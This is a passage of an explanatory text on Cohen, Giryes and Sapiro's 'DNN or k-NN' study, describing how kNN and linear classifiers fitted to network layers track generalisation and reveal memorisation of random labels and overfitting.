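Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018) show in *DNN or k-NN* that a perfect training score can be misleading. They trained image networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then fitted a kNN classifier with k = 30 and two linear classifiers, a logistic regression and a support vector machine, to the vectors at each layer. With true labels, accuracy improved gradually with depth, and at the last hidden layer all three classifiers matched the network's own test accuracy. Cohen and colleagues then trained networks on random labels, which can't be predicted for new images. The classifiers fitted these labels too, but only in the last layers.

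Comparing the kNN vote with the network's output was more informative. Cohen and colleagues measured how far the two sets of class probabilities differed. While a network was generalising, this difference changed in the same way on training and test images. Once the network had memorised random labels, the difference fell to almost zero on training images and rose on test images. They found a similar pattern with true labels when they made a network overfit by training it on a subset of the images without weight decay or data augmentation. The two linear classifiers showed this pattern less reliably.

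This comparison needs new images but not their labels, so it could be useful where unlabelled images are plentiful. However, Cohen and colleagues used it to detect overfitting within single training runs, not to rank finished networks. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) also reports that networks differ qualitatively from kNN classifiers, because a kNN classifier is fixed by its data and settings, whereas networks can memorise the same data in many ways.

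Neighbour label agreement might avoid the ceiling at an early layer, where the classes still overlap, as they do for the first-layer DB index. Cohen and colleagues did not test early-layer agreement as a predictor of the gap. Even a few hundred labelled images that the network has not seen are enough to measure its accuracy directly, without these proxies.
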